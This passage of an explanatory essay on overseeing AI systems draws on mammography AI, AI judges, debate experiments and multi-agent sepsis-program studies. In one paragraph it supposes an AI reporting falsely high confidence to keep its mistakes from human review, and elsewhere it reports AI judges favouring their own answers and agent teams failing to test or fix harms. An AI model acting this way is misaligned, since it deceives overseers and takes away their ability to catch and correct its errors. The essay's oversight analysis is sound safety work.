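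An AI should also point to evidence that people can check. The London system's boxes let researchers see when it had flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place, which a score alone would have hidden. In programming, a critic can provide an input that makes the program fail, which a judge can run without trusting the critic. In fact-checking, an AI can provide quotations, and Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that each one appeared on the web page.

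Arbiters need to know how past cases turned out. Knowing the AI's general weaknesses was not enough for the London arbiters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 percent. Without this feedback, the first persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the second 48 percent, so people did not learn from experience alone which adviser to trust.

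The number of flags has to suit the people who review them, because a looser threshold can add hundreds of reviews for a single extra cancer, as it did in Aberdeen. Trębacz and colleagues use a formula to decide whether a comment on code is worth a programmer's time:

value of a flag = P(right) × benefit − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a review comment takes five minutes, and the trust lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another five minutes. A comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 15 percent chance of being right. This calculation treats each comment separately, but reviewers get tired as they check more of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes an AI guard that selects which of 125 actions to refer for human approval. To catch every dangerous action, it had to refer almost every harmless one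 too. The number it should refer therefore depends on how many the reviewer can handle.

Finally, thresholds need resetting after updates. An upgrade to mammography equipment can change how often an AI flags cases, and a new version of a language model could become more confident without becoming more accurate. An overseer should retest the reviewers as well as the AI, because reviewers also change. Jain and colleagues' raters outgrew help that had once been useful.

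### When the right answer never arrives

A mammography AI performs one narrow task, and a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually shows whether many of its results were right. A general AI system might write a business strategy or a research plan whose quality nobody can determine, even years later. It also does many kinds of work, and its confidence may be reliable for some kinds but misleading for others.

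Recording the first human verdict and limiting the number of flags still work when no one knows the correct answer. Thresholds become harder to set, because an overseer who sees only how often the AI raises a flag can control the workload but not the errors. The London services were in this position when they adjusted their AI after two weeks. Each kind of work also needs its own threshold.

Feedback, error counts and random samples all depend on someone eventually finding out who was right. One substitute is to mix in tasks with known answers, as Britain's quality assurance scheme does for mammogram readers, so that reviewers can get feedback within minutes. But these tasks may be easier than the real work, or different in kind, so good results on them are weaker evidence than a biopsy.

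Contradictions can also reveal some of a checker's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, so exactly one is true. If a checker accepts both, an overseer can tell that it is wrong about one without knowing which. But the test misses a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

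In Stockholm, a second radiologist's agreement with the first was weaker evidence of cancer than the AI's agreement, because radiologists tend to raise the same false alarms. An AI that checks another AI may likewise share its errors, which would make its agreement weaker evidence too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

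Adding more AI judges then helps very little. If K judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, a formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that their votes are worth as much as those of this many independent judges:

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent judges (3 ÷ 2.6). In the *SLMJury* experiments, the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

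AI judges may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions. All eight ranked their own answers higher than other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this bias only slightly.

The lesson about random samples still applies, but the samples must include cases on which nobody disagreed. If the same model writes and reviews code, as in OpenAI's system, it will not flag a mistake it cannot recognise, so there is no flag for anyone to dismiss. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a smaller share of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. An overseer could have people, or tools that do not rely on a language model, examine a random sample of the work that every AI checker has approved, much as the Brazilian pathologists stained slides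 on which everyone had agreed.

### When the AI can argue its case

A mammography AI marks an area but offers no argument when arbiters dismiss it, whereas a language model can explain its answer, flatter and respond to objections. In Jones and colleagues' comparison, AI advisers persuaded people 83 percent of the time and human advisers did so 65 percent of the time.

Debate does not fully protect the judge from this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, unnecessary length, faulty logic or a strong first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

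Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect than they found. But this selection makes the experiment more relevant to training, where an AI would also keep whatever worked, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did with long criticisms.

Recording the human verdict first becomes more valuable here, because it shows how far an argument moved the judge. Evidence remains useful only if the judge can check it without relying on the AI's account of it. Even genuine quotations can mislead if the AI leaves out those that count against its answer, which is a good reason to have a critic look for what was omitted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out.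 If these add up to 30 percent, a false claim would survive three independent checks less than 3 percent of the time. But an argument that misleads someone at the first check may well mislead them at the next two, so the real figure could be close to 30 percent.

Oversight based on confidence would face a further problem if the AI system had a stake in the outcome. Such a system could report high confidence to keep its mistakes from human review, which a mammography AI has no reason to do. Jain and colleagues give possible sabotage of this kind as one reason not to rely fully on AI raters. To guard against it, overseers can also have people review a random sample of the high-confidence cases, chosen by a process that the AI cannot influence.

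### When each checker relies on the others

Adding reviewers does not always increase checking. In the Articulate Pro study, one pathologist left a suspicious spot for the AI to catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem among AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks.

In one experiment, a good result on one kind of work gave little assurance about another. AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share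 of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. When the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, the gap between the same model's teams and single agents was only 3 points.

Reviews did not reliably solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams still tended to keep to their own part of the program. They tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they noticed.

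This pattern is called diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models tested, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams' programs. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were similar in testing, noticing problems and fixing them. This fits diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and the AI that identified them in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. For the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

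The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written statement of the safety requirements. Together, these steps raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. In human oversight, too, someone should be responsible for each final decision and have the time and authority to investigate it. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its team can make sure someone tests the finished program, but it may still miss errors that the rest of the team misses.
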